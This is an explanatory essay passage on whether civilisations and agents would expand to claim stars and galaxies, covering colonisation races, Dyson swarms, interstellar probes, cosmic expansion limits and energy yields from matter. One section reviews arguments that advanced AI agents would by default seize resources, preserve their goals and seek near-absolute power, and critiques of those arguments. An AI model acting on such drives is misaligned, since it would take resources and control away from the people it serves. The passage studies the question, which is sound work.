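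Enforceable property rights would change the race most directly, because an owner who expects to keep a star can use it slowly. But in an exchange with Wei Dai, Hanson pointed out that property rules could only slow the colonisation wave, so anyone who broke them would get ahead. Since the colonists already travel at the fastest speed they can sustain, the resources needed to catch a rule-breaker grow roughly exponentially with the size of the lead. Dai suggested that rival regions might put their resources into their borders and leave their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said it would take a model to find out.

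Selection acts on what colonists do at the frontier, whatever their reasons. A lineage that cares about art or happy lives could race to claim stars so that it can use them for those ends later. It would then be racing for the reasons given in the argument from planning.

### Resources as a means to almost any end

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would by default have "basic drives" to protect themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources. Nick Bostrom refined this in 2012 into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because these are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. An agent here is any system that has goals and chooses actions it expects to achieve them. Bostrom added the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a high level of intelligence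 is compatible with almost any final goal. Together the two theses suggest that people could predict some of an AI's behaviour without knowing its final goals.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put the claim about resources into mathematics. They divide the universe into regions, each in some state. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region. Some actions need resources, and some produce them. The agent gives each region's final state a score and chooses the plan with the highest total:

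U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Now suppose the agent doesn't care about a certain region, so its score there is the same whatever happens. Let u be the best total it can reach elsewhere without any resources from that region. Suppose also that it could run a "cheap lunch" there, a project that returns whatever resources are put into it, as solar panels generate the energy used to make them. The main theorem is that if the proceeds would let the agent score more than u elsewhere, every optimal plan takes resources from the region. Harvesting doesn't change the agent's score in the region and raises its total, so a plan that leaves the region alone can't be the best one.

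An agent that cares a little about the region will still harvest its resources if they would add more value elsewhere than the agent could lose there. For example, it will harvest if it could lose at most 5 points in the region and would gain 8 points elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that intelligent rational agents will tend to seize all available resources. Their theorem proves only that the best plan takes *some* resources from a region the agent doesn't care about. The stronger claim rests on a toy example, the Bit Universe, in which every region is a row of cells reading 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 for a unit of energy, which turns the cell permanently into an X, and it can use a unit to flip a 0 to a 1 or back. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions start with enough 0s, the agent burns every cell in the region it doesn't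 care about, or all but one. If two cells were left unburned there, the agent could always do better by burning them, either to flip a remaining 0 elsewhere or to avoid burning a cell in a region it values.

The agent in this example has no rivals, needs no more resources for the last cell than for the first, and always wants more 1s. It also has no reason to hurry, since only the final state counts and it decides when to stop. So the argument from planning supports gathering a large stock of energy and using it where it is most useful, but not using as many watts as possible at every moment. An agent with a long future would want control of distant fuel early, before someone else took it or it went to waste, and might then leave it unburned for a very long time.

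### Appetites that can be satisfied

How much an agent gathers depends on how its goal responds to more resources. Suppose that one agent's utility, the number it tries to make as large as possible, is simply proportional to its resources R. It always wants more, and the billionth star is worth as much to it as the first. Another agent has utility

U(R) = 1 − e^(−R/R₀)

where R₀ is a fixed amount, perhaps the output of one power station. Its utility can never exceed 1, and it gets close quickly.

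| Resources | Utility | Left to gain |
|---|---|---|
| R₀ | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 5 R₀ | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 10 R₀ | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |
| 20 R₀ | 0.999999998 | 0.000000002 |

At 20 R₀ this agent has about two billionths of its utility left to gain from consumption, but it might still gather more as insurance. If it keeps everything in one place, with a one-in-a-million chance of losing it all, then adding a second store of the same size with an independent risk would reduce the chance of losing everything to one in a trillion. That is worth about a millionth of its utility, or about 500 times the most that extra consumption could add. A third store would add almost nothing. The demand for insurance is therefore limited too, unless the danger comes from growing rivals, against whom no fixed reserve is safe.

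The two agents differ most when gathering is dangerous. Suppose each holds 20 R₀ and can enter a fight with an even chance of tripling its holdings or losing everything. The agent with proportional utility accepts, because it would end up with 30 R₀ on average. The satiable agent refuses, because tripling its holdings would barely raise its utility, so fighting would cut its expected utility by about half.

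A satiable goal is a weaker safeguard than this suggests. R₀ could be as large as the output of a galaxy. The agent might also have a slight preference for more resources without limit, worth a millionth of its utility for each extra R₀. At 20 R₀, further resources would add about 500 times as much utility through that preference as through the main goal, so the preference would drive what the agent does next. Herbert Simon proposed in 1956 that an agent could "satisfice", accepting any plan that is good enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares are not sure this is safe either, because building another, more powerful agent might be a good enough plan.

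The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it takes for a means to "promote" a goal. The satiable agent shows why this matters. If anything that raises the chance of success by a billionth promotes the goal, then endless gathering promotes nearly every goal, but an agent with other things to do could reasonably ignore so small a gain.

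### Do random goals lead to gathering?

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* assumes, for the sake of argument, that an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what a rational agent with such desires would probably do. It argues that having more resources would usually be useful, but that pursuing them is not necessarily rational, because the pursuit takes time and can fail. For example, an AI that only wants to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to invent new technology first.

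Gallow proves that if nothing favours one possible future over another in advance, then for any two plans, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. Random desires do make the agent more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, keep its present desires or leave more choices open later. Gallow finds no general bias towards resources, survival or technology.

The even odds apply only when comparing two individual plans. Suppose an agent has a hundred plans, each equally likely to be its favourite, and ninety-nine of them start with gathering energy. The agent has even odds of preferring any one of those ninety-nine to the plan that doesn't, but there is a 99% chance that its favourite overall starts with gathering energy. Gallow gives a similar example, in which an agent can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and agrees that it will very probably wait. But Gallow denies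 that keeping choices open amounts to seeking power or safety. If playing Russian roulette gave survivors more choices, and the safe option ended the game, most agents with random desires would prefer to play.

So the dispute is mostly about what resources make possible in practice. For an agent choosing between large projects in space, having more energy probably makes far more plans possible than it rules out, since nearly all such projects need a lot of it. But if the agent has to fight for the energy, or spend years gathering it instead of pursuing its goal, the effort could easily rule out more plans than it makes possible.

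In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis. He treats a situation as a set of lotteries, each giving the probability of every possible outcome under one of the agent's strategies. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider set. If one situation offers all the lotteries of another and some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the situation with more lotteries. If the wider set extends the narrower one in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1, and will accept at least a small sacrifice or risk to get it. More money, energy or computing power might have this effect, though Tarsney concedes that it takes quite a bit of idealisation to suppose that they help with *every* goal.

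Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so no ranking of them by power works for all goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out any one of them and makes the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it raise any one outcome's chance to 1 in 4, leaving each of the others at 1 in 12. An agent that likes every outcome except one should choose A, which guarantees success, because B leaves a 1 in 12 chance of the bad outcome. An agent that likes only one outcome should choose B, because A gives it only a 1 in 9 chance. Without knowing whether the agent likes many outcomes or few, nobody can say which option it is more likely to choose.

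The uncertainty shrinks as the power an agent could gain approaches total control. Most agents would be tempted by nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty, unless they expect to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice too much to try for it. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict rather little where many agents hold each other in check and grabbing power is risky. Hanson's selection argument requires that kind of rivalry, so the two arguments are strongest under opposite conditions.

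Neither Tarsney nor Gallow claims that real AI systems will have random goals, and training might make them averse to seeking power. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad reviews a family of earlier theorems, including the one by Benson-Tilsen and Soares. According to Tarsney's summary, Thorstad argues that they give little support to worries about catastrophe.

To gather resources across a galaxy, an agent would also have to keep the same goals for a very long time. Gallow finds that in many simple cases, an agent with random desires would tend to favour preserving them. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an AI that started collecting stars to serve a goal could drop that goal without an error in reasoning, and something else would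 have to keep a plan stable for millions of years.

### The case for restraint

People can be rich while using far less power than a star produces. Thirty billion people using 10,000 watts each, more than four times today's average, would need 3 × 10¹⁴ watts. That is less than a five-hundredth of the sunlight reaching Earth, or 0.85 on the Kardashev scale. A civilisation that wanted more computing could first improve its computers. Today's are so far from the Landauer limit that better ones might provide as much extra computing as a great many more stars would, without the years of delay in sending messages between stars.

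These figures show only that a civilisation could stop growing. To argue that it would, several scientists have appealed to selection against expansion or aggression. Hanson quotes the astronomer Michael Papagiannis, who argued in 1984 that the distances between stars limit growth, and that only civilisations which replace material growth with other goals survive the resulting crisis. Carl Sagan and William Newman similarly argued that aggressive societies destroy themselves once they have powerful enough weapons, so the societies that last long enough to settle the galaxy are the least inclined to conquer it.

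Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, apply a related idea to the question of why nobody has seen a galaxy-spanning civilisation. Their popular version, *Where Have All the Aliens Gone?* (2010), starts from Enrico Fermi's calculation that a civilisation expanding exponentially at even 1 per cent of light speed could fill the galaxy in 10 million years. They question whether such growth is sustainable. Perhaps civilisations that grow fast collapse, and the ones that last grow slowly or not at all. Likavčan (2024), in *The Grass of the Universe*, uses their solution to think about the Earth's possible futures.

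Limits on fast growth don't rule out slow expansion. Going from one star to a hundred billion in 10 million years takes average growth of only 0.00025 per cent a year. A civilisation could spend thousands of years at each star and still finish in that time. The sustainability argument can therefore explain an empty galaxy only if civilisations also give up this slow growth, or if something else stops them.

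The standard objection to expecting restraint is that one exception is enough. Hanson's essay *The Great Filter* argues that those who decline to replicate end up outnumbered by those who do. If a thousand groups each had a 99 per cent chance of staying restrained, and they decided independently, the chance that all of them would is about 1 in 23,000. The objection is strong against restraint that depends on each group's wisdom or taste. It is much weaker if the groups don't decide independently, or if expansion ruins whoever attempts it, since the exceptions would then fail too.

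Coordination could prevent a race for resources. By Hanson's reasoning about rule-breakers, it would have to come early, because stopping a probe before launch is much easier than chasing it across the galaxy, and any later enforcement would have to come from colonists already nearby. The rules would not need to forbid gathering resources. If each group could trust that its claim to a distant star would hold, it could travel slowly instead of burning fuel just to arrive first.

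But an authority able to stop every group on every world from slipping away would hold near-absolute power. Tarsney expects agents with most kinds of goals to be tempted by such power, so the groups might end Hanson's race but then compete to become the authority. The winner's goals would determine how much of the galaxy it then gathered, and for whom.

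## How far and how fast a civilisation could spread

Before a civilisation could claim other galaxies, it would need enough power at home to launch probes to them. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts and the Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶, so humanity's power use would have to double 44 times to match the Sun's output. Under the most ambitious published scheme, this would take about thirty years, with machines building more machines. No simple physical limit rules out such fast growth within one solar system, but it can't continue between the stars, because the speed of light limits the fractional growth in an expanding sphere's volume to 3/t a year, where t is the number of years since the expansion began.

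### Taking Mercury apart

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) asked whether humanity could send self-replicating probes to every galaxy within reach. Their first step is to build a Dyson swarm from Mercury, which is close to the Sun and full of metal. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as its orbit, would come to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, the same as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Mirrors could be far thinner.

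Lifting all of Mercury against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, so the builders can't supply all that energy in advance. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface and use the power to launch material, which they make into collectors that send back more power. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable power, that a tenth of that power lifts material, that half the material is suitable for collectors, and that turning it into working collectors takes five years.

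Armstrong and Sandberg's figures imply exponential growth. Sunlight at Mercury's distance is about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the first square kilometre of collectors yields 3 billion watts of usable power, of which 300 million go to lifting material off the planet. At 9 million joules per kilogram, that lifts 33 kilograms a second, or about 5 million tonnes in five years. Half of that mass is enough to build roughly 670 square kilometres of collectors. Six such cycles, each multiplying the collector area by 670, would produce more than the 4 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres needed for a complete sphere. In their fuller calculation, Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass removed in the last four years.

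The exact inputs matter little. If collectors were ten times as heavy, each round would multiply the area by 67, and the job would take about nine rounds.

Heat is a more serious problem. In Armstrong and Sandberg's budget, nine joules go to processing and losses for every joule that lifts material. Suppose that just one of those nine turns into heat on Mercury's surface, and that only half of the lifting happens in the last four years. The surface would have to be at about 6,400 K to radiate that heat away, hotter than the surface of the Sun. A bare planet at 1,000 K would lose heat so slowly that the job would take about 13,000 years. The builders could add enormous radiators or do most of the processing in orbit, and Armstrong and Sandberg mention the difficulty of cooling the core. Still, thirty years looks much too short for the scheme as they describe it.

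The delay may not matter for launching probes. A swarm catching 1 per cent of the Sun's light could supply enough energy, and building it would take only a small part of Mercury.

### Whether anyone could build it

The scheme depends on automation. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will be able to copy anything that happens in nature, including self-replication and intelligence, and to automate any possible task. Nobody has yet built a machine that makes a copy of itself from raw rock, let alone one that also makes the computers, motors and furnaces needed to mine a planet.

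Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, argues in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that hardly anyone has tried to estimate how hard it would be to build technologies such as Dyson swarms or near-light-speed spacecraft. The group finds it quite plausible that AI will improve very quickly once it automates its own research. Many forecasts add that a large population of such AIs would have these technologies within a few years, but that depends on how hard they are to build. Epoch AI proposes picking one technology, fixing some assumptions about the number, speed and equipment of the AI workers, and working out how long they would take to build it.

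The only public example Epoch AI could think of is by Damon Binder, a physicist who studies risks from biology and AI at the funder Coefficient Giving. *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* describes his design for solar power on Earth, built by abundant robot labour. It starts from the energy payback time, the time a power system takes to generate the energy used to make it. An economy that runs on such systems can't keep growing faster than they can generate the energy needed to build their own replacements.

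Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, mostly because manufacturers build them to survive decades outdoors. Binder designs panels, cables and batteries to last one year. Including storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission, his system generates the energy used to make it in about ten days. Once he includes the factories and the delays in building them, the system could double every 16 days at best. With a further delay of twelve days at each link in the supply chain, the shortest doubling time across his four designs would still be between about ten days and a month.

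Covering all the Earth's land with this system would yield about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, 300 times what humanity uses now. Reaching that level would take about eight doublings, or four months at Binder's fastest rate. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out much sooner, at around 10¹⁴ watts, though the oceans hold more iodine and other panel designs might not need caesium.

These figures set an upper limit on how fast energy could grow if nothing else held it back. Binder expects robots, vehicles and computer chips to be harder to speed up, because their supply chains are longer. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates a doubling time of about a year for an economy that uses existing production methods with all labour automated. At that rate, covering the land would take at least eight years. A forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse,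 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering, working out what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly achieve. Epoch AI's examples of its successes include Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuel rockets could go fast enough for space travel, 41 years before one reached space, and Arthur C. Clarke, who described a worldwide network of communication satellites about 19 years before one existed. Epoch AI picked these examples because they worked, and admits that a full list with the failures might look much worse.

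Tsiolkovsky could use his calculation to rule out gunpowder and recommend liquid fuel, but not to predict when the first rocket would fly or what it would cost. Similarly, a sound design for a Dyson swarm can show that energy and materials are not the obstacle and set an upper limit on how much of each is needed, but it can't show when the swarm would be built or that thousands of untested parts would work together. Armstrong and Sandberg answer that most of their steps have alternatives, so the failure of one design wouldn't make the plan fail. This is a fair reply for collectors and launchers, but not for self-replication, which every version of the plan needs.

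### A million satellites

On 30 January 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites in the United States, for permission to launch up to a million solar-powered data centres. Elon Musk called the project a first step towards Type II. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives their altitude as 500 to 2,000 kilometres.

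The FCC approved SpaceX's plan on 25 November 2026. Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had asked it to refuse, and the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that the objections were partly about collisions and failed disposal. According to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*, the approval covers only certain radio links, and SpaceX must submit more documents about debris before it uses many of the higher orbits. The company must have one satellite working by November 2033, a tenth of them by 2035 and all of them by November 2040. About 17,000 satellites are in orbit now. CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers* reports from the company's share-offering documents that SpaceX expects to start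 as early as 2028.

Suppose each satellite collected a megawatt, which would take a few thousand square metres of solar panels. A million such satellites would supply 10¹² watts, which is a twentieth of humanity's present power use and one part in 380 trillion of the Sun's output. Reaching Type II from there would take another 48 doublings of power.

Adding more satellites in the same orbits wouldn't produce a Type II civilisation either. All the sunlight crossing a disc that reaches 2,000 kilometres above the Earth's surface comes to about 3 × 10¹⁷ watts, less than a billionth of the Sun's output. A Type II civilisation needs collectors around the Sun, and probably material from somewhere other than Earth. Engineers might learn from orbital data centres how to run large solar-powered machines in space and get rid of their heat. But SpaceX would build its satellites on the ground and launch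 them on rockets, while the Mercury scheme depends on machines that make more machines in space.

### What a probe has to do

Armstrong and Sandberg propose using a star's power to send a probe straight to each galaxy, whereas earlier writers mostly pictured short hops, with each colony launching the next. Almost nothing between galaxies would slow a probe down, so a longer trip would mainly take more time. On arrival, the probe would build its own Dyson swarm and send copies to the other stars of that galaxy at nearly the same time. Two or three generations of probes could then claim almost every star within reach. Hanson's selection for speed would have little effect, because it needs many generations of colonies.

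The replicator, the part of the probe that copies itself, is the most uncertain. Robert Freitas's 1980 design has a 500-tonne replicator and takes 500 years to make a copy. Armstrong and Sandberg choose 30 grams, pointing out that an acorn can weigh a gram and still grow into a large solar-powered structure, and that a few grams could hold all the data a probe needs. But an acorn grows in soil, water and air that other living things have prepared, and it doesn't have to make computer chips. Armstrong and Sandberg keep 500 tonnes as their upper limit, nearly 17 million times the weight of their preferred design.

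A machine that stays at home would launch the probe. One option is a coilgun, which pushes the probe along a line of magnets. To reach 90 per cent of light speed while accelerating at a thousand times the Earth's gravity, the probe would need a track about 80 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Lasers could push the probe without a track.

*Braking* makes the probe heavy, because it must carry the means to stop. For a rocket whose exhaust leaves at a fraction s of light speed, the change in speed is

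v = c tanh(s ln(m₀/m₁))

where m₀ is the mass before braking and m₁ the mass left at the end. The function tanh keeps v below c. Armstrong and Sandberg use s = 0.567 for antimatter, 0.084 for nuclear fusion and 0.040 for nuclear fission. To stop a 30-gram replicator, they need these launch masses:

| Speed | Antimatter | Fusion | Fission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 0.08 kg | 20 kg | 31 tonnes |
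| 80% | 0.2 kg | 14 tonnes | 32 million tonnes |
| 99% | 3.2 kg | 1.3 billion tonnes | 2.9 × 10²⁴ tonnes |

The last entry is nearly 500 times the mass of the Earth. Because the mass depends exponentially on s, a small drop in the engine's efficiency greatly increases the mass required. If fission were half as efficient as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, the 31-tonne probe would need to be about 300 times as heavy. They concede that fission efficiency may be the least conservative of their assumptions. The engine also has to shrink as the rocket burns fuel. They allow 5 per cent of the rocket's mass for everything that isn't fuel and assume the probe uses this up as exhaust too, so when 60 grams remain, the fusion reactor and its nozzle weigh about 1.5 grams.

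A magnetic sail would avoid much of this. It is a large magnetic field that slows the probe by pushing against the thin gas and magnetic fields around the target galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg leave the sail out to keep their design conservative. Its drag weakens as the probe slows, so a small rocket would still have to do the last of the braking.

*Dust* destroys probes at these speeds. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can survive the energy of a hand grenade, about 800,000 joules. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain of about a billionth of a gram carries that much. If A is the probe's frontal area, d the distance and ρ the number of dangerous grains per unit volume, the number of probes needed for one to survive on average is

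R = e^(dAρ)

For the most distant galaxies and a probe with a front of one square centimetre, R is about 31. They round this up to 40 probes per galaxy to guarantee an arrival, but 40 would give the most distant galaxies only about a 73 per cent chance of receiving one. A 99 per cent chance would take around 140 probes, which the civilisation could easily supply, and nearer galaxies need fewer.

Frontal area matters much more. With an area of ten square centimetres, the formula gives nearly 10¹⁵ probes per galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore assume that a probe can fold up to a frontal area of one square centimetre while it coasts. At the density of water, a 5-kilogram antimatter probe would then be a needle some 50 metres long, and their 15-tonne fusion probe would be 150 kilometres long. A wider probe would need protection, such as a sacrificial shield flying ahead to break up incoming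 grains and a magnetic field to deflect the fragments. Armstrong and Sandberg mention such shields but leave them out of the calculation.

Steering takes little fuel by comparison. When a probe sets out, the newest light from its target may be billions of years old. A galaxy that drifts at 300 kilometres a second moves 10 million light years in 10 billion years, so the probe will have to correct its course. An early correction would use a couple of per cent of a fusion rocket's mass. Keeping the cameras, computers and engines working for all that time is harder. Dust is so much thicker inside the Milky Way than between galaxies that launching directly from the Sun may not be feasible, and Armstrong and Sandberg suggest staging posts roughly ten thousand light years outside the galaxy.

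### The energy bill

Getting a probe of mass m up to speed v takes

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

At 90 per cent of light speed, γ − 1 is 1.29, so a 50-tonne probe has a kinetic energy of 5.8 × 10²¹ joules, close to ten years of humanity's present energy use. A trillion such probes would have about 6 × 10³³ joules, roughly half a year of the Sun's output.

Armstrong and Sandberg's title promises six hours. Their longest launch is for the fusion design, and it differs from the trillion heavy probes in three ways:

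| | Fusion design | Heavy probes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of probes | 1.5 billion | 1 trillion |
| Mass of each | 15 tonnes | 50 tonnes |
| Speed | 80% of light speed | 90% of light speed |
| Total energy | 1.4 × 10³⁰ J | 5.8 × 10³³ J |
| Sun's output, no losses | 1 hour | 6 months |
| Sun's output, with losses | 6 hours | 2.9 years |

The last row uses their assumptions that the swarm turns a third of the sunlight into power and that the launcher transfers half of that power to the probes. The heavy fleet needs about 4,200 times as much energy, mostly because it has about 660 times as many probes. The fusion design sends only two probes to each galaxy, since dust is less dangerous to slower probes. A trillion probes would be enough to send about 200 to every galaxy that coasting probes could reach at 90 per cent of light speed.

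Six hours of the Sun's output is the energy needed for the launches, not the time they would take. Launching 1.5 billion probes in six hours would mean 70,000 launches every second. A civilisation could get the same energy by using 1 per cent of the Sun's light for 25 days, or a much smaller share for centuries.

The figure also assumes the 30-gram replicator. With the 500-tonne one, the same launch would take the Sun's whole output for 11,400 years. Nobody knows how to build either machine, so the estimate ranges from hours to millennia. Armstrong and Sandberg consider even the longer time insignificant on a cosmic scale, but whether they are right depends on how quickly galaxies are moving out of reach.

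### The edge of the reachable universe

Space between distant galaxies is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up, so light that leaves the Earth today will never reach most of the galaxies astronomers can see. Ord (2021) calculates how far that light can get in *The Edges of Our Universe*.

Let a(t) be the scale factor, the size of space at time t compared with its size now. Today a is 1. In a short time dt, light travels a distance c dt, but once space has stretched by a factor a, that covers only c dt/a on a map of the galaxies as they are today. Physicists call distance on such a map comoving distance. The farthest that light leaving now can ever get is the sum of all these steps:

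D = ∫ c dt / a(t), from now to the infinite future

In the standard model of cosmology, the scale factor of the universe, a, will eventually double every 12 billion years. If it already did, a traveller at the speed of light would cover half as much distance in each 12 billion years as in the previous 12 billion, measured at today's scale, and could never get further than 12/ln 2, or 17.3, billion light years. Space is currently expanding slightly faster than that, which reduces the limit to 16.5 billion light years. Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie within this distance, less than 5 per cent of those now observable.

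He calls this region the affectable universe. Only light can get to its edge. A probe does worse for two reasons, and people often count only one of them. It is slower than light to begin with, and the expansion of space keeps slowing it relative to the galaxies it passes. If it starts at a fraction β of light speed and coasts, its speed falls to

v = cp / √(a² + p²), where p = β / √(1 − β²)

A probe launched at 50 per cent of the speed of light slows to 28 per cent by the time space has doubled in size, while one launched at 99 per cent slows only to 96 per cent.

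A common rule of thumb, which leaves out this slowing, is that a probe at half the speed of light reaches half as far as light, and so an eighth as many galaxies, because volume grows with the cube of distance. The next table compares this cube rule with Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for coasting probes. It gives each result as a share of the galaxies that light could reach, which lie within 15.5 billion light years according to their slightly older cosmological data.

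| Launch speed | Distance reached (light years) | Galaxies reached | Share when coasting | Share by the cube rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 4.0 billion | 116 million | 1.8% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 7.6 billion | 762 million | 12% | 51% |
| 99% | 13.3 billion | 4.1 billion | 64% | 97% |

The rule overestimates the share of galaxies a coasting probe could reach, by a factor of about seven at half of light speed and one and a half at 99 per cent of light speed. At 90 per cent of light speed, the rule gives 73 per cent of the galaxies, but the probe could reach only about 23 per cent.

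Ord also states the cube rule, but for craft that maintain their speed. They could do so by stopping every few million light years to build a new launcher and set off again. A thousand-year stop adds little to a flight of millions of years. Stopping brings back the short hops that Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to avoid, and each hop adds another chance of failure. But at half the speed of light, it would bring seven times as many galaxies within reach, without the enormous braking masses that faster probes need. A civilisation that never gets beyond fission rockets would have good reason to travel this way.

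The shares are more reliable than the counts, which depend on which galaxies are included. Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies, and at the galaxy density they use, light could reach about 6 billion, compared with Ord's 20 billion. A craft that leaves the Earth at less than about 0.2 per cent of light speed can't escape the Milky Way's gravity.

All of this assumes that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, keeps a constant density, as it does in the standard model. If it thins out quickly enough as space expands, the integral grows without limit and every galaxy can eventually be reached. If it grows denser, the expansion will one day tear everything apart, and a civilisation would have much less time. Ord reports that the measurements fit constant dark energy to within about 10 per cent but don't exclude the alternatives.

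### What a delay costs

Each year the edge of the affectable universe comes about one light year closer. The radius is 16.5 billion light years and volume depends on its cube, so the share lost each year is 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or about one part in 5 billion, which is three galaxies. Ord's figures for longer delays are below.

| Delay | Share of galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
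| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but the 55 in the Local Group |

The Local Group is the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and Andromeda, and gravity will keep it together. The percentages are nearly the same for slower craft, since their reach shrinks in proportion.

Each year of delay loses three galaxies, which is enormous by human standards but a tiny fraction of the galaxies within reach. Ord argues that the fraction matters more for most purposes, and that a year's wait is worthwhile if it makes the probes faster, or success more likely, by one part in 5 billion. If cooling Mercury stretched the work to 13,000 years, the civilisation would lose about 40,000 galaxies, or 0.0002 per cent. Collecting the 11,400 years of sunlight needed for the heaviest replicators would lose slightly fewer. Armstrong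 and Sandberg were therefore too optimistic about how quickly the work could go, but this makes almost no difference to how much of the universe a civilisation could reach. Whether the loss matters morally is a separate dispute.

Faster probes make a much bigger difference. Raising the launch speed from 80 to 99 per cent of light speed multiplies the number of galaxies reached by more than five. A civilisation could wait over a billion years for that improvement and still reach more galaxies than it would by launching the slower probes immediately.

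### Bringing the stars home

A civilisation could reach galaxies whose energy it could never bring home. Colonies more than 8.2 billion light years away, half the radius of the affectable universe, could never get a message back to Earth. Within about 150 billion years, every group of galaxies will be cut off from every other. A civilisation that wanted to use its resources together would have to collect them in one place before then. Ord puts the upper bound on what it could collect at about 2 billion galaxies' worth of matter, with the real limit lower because moving matter uses some of it up.

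The physicist Dan Hooper proposed in *Life Versus Dark Energy* (2018) that a civilisation could gather stars from other galaxies. It would build Dyson swarms around them and use the captured energy to push them towards home. Stars with between about 0.2 and 1 times the Sun's mass suit this best, because heavier ones burn out on the way and lighter ones are too dim to power the journey. Hooper estimated that the civilisation could gather stars from several tens of millions of parsecs away (a parsec is 3.26 light years) and end up with several thousand times as much energy as it would have otherwise.

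Accelerating the stars is the difficult part. If a Sun-like star sent all its light out in one direction, the recoil would add only about 20 kilometres a second to its speed in a billion years. Galaxies 100 million light years away are receding at about 2,000 kilometres a second. Overcoming that would require a far stronger engine, such as one that used the star's energy to throw some of its matter backwards at high speed. The civilisation would then use up some of each star's fuel to bring the rest home.

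## How much energy matter can yield, and when to spend it

A civilisation that moved stars to its home region would burn up part of each star on the way. How serious that loss is depends on how much energy the civilisation could extract from matter, and letting stars shine is one of the least efficient ways to extract it.

### Energy per kilogram

By Einstein's formula E = mc², one kilogram of any matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, enough to run the world for about 80 minutes at today's rate of energy use. Stars release very little of this energy. They fuse hydrogen into helium, which weighs 0.7 per cent less than the hydrogen it forms from, and the missing mass is released as energy. A star like the Sun fuses only about a tenth of its hydrogen before it swells up and dies. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković calculate in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that such a star radiates away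 about 0.07 per cent of its mass over its life.

Black holes can extract much more energy from matter. Matter that falls straight into one takes nearly all its energy with it, but matter that arrives with some sideways motion goes into orbit and joins a disc. Friction in the disc heats the matter until it glows, and it spirals slowly inwards, radiating energy until it reaches the last stable orbit. Around a hole that doesn't spin, this releases 1 − √(8/9), or 5.7 per cent, of the matter's mass as energy. Matter can orbit closer to a spinning hole, and at the maximum spin the share is 1 − 1/√3, or 42 per cent. Light from the disc slows the hole's spin slightly, so about 32 per cent is a more realistic limit.

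A black hole's spin also stores energy. Its horizon, the boundary past which nothing returns, can't shrink in area unless quantum effects become important. A black hole at maximum spin has the same horizon area as a non-spinning one with 71 per cent of its mass, so a civilisation could extract at most the other 29 per cent as energy by slowing its spin.

In 1974 Stephen Hawking calculated that quantum effects make black holes leak radiation until nothing is left. Large holes do this too slowly to be useful. One with the mass of the Sun would give off about 10⁻²⁸ watts and last 2 × 10⁶⁷ years. Nobody knows how to make a hole small enough to last only a billion years. It would weigh around 2 × 10¹¹ kilograms, as much as a small mountain, and be smaller than a proton. On average it would supply about 3 per cent of humanity's present power, much of it as gamma rays and neutrinos.

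| Source | Share of mass released | Joules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Burning petrol | 0.00000005% | 5 × 10⁷ |
| A Sun-like star's light over its life | 0.07% | 6 × 10¹³ |
| Fusing pure hydrogen into helium | 0.7% | 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Disc around a still black hole | 5.7% | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Braking a black hole at maximum spin | 29% | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Disc around a hole at maximum spin | 42% | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Hawking radiation | nearly 100% | 9 × 10¹⁶ |

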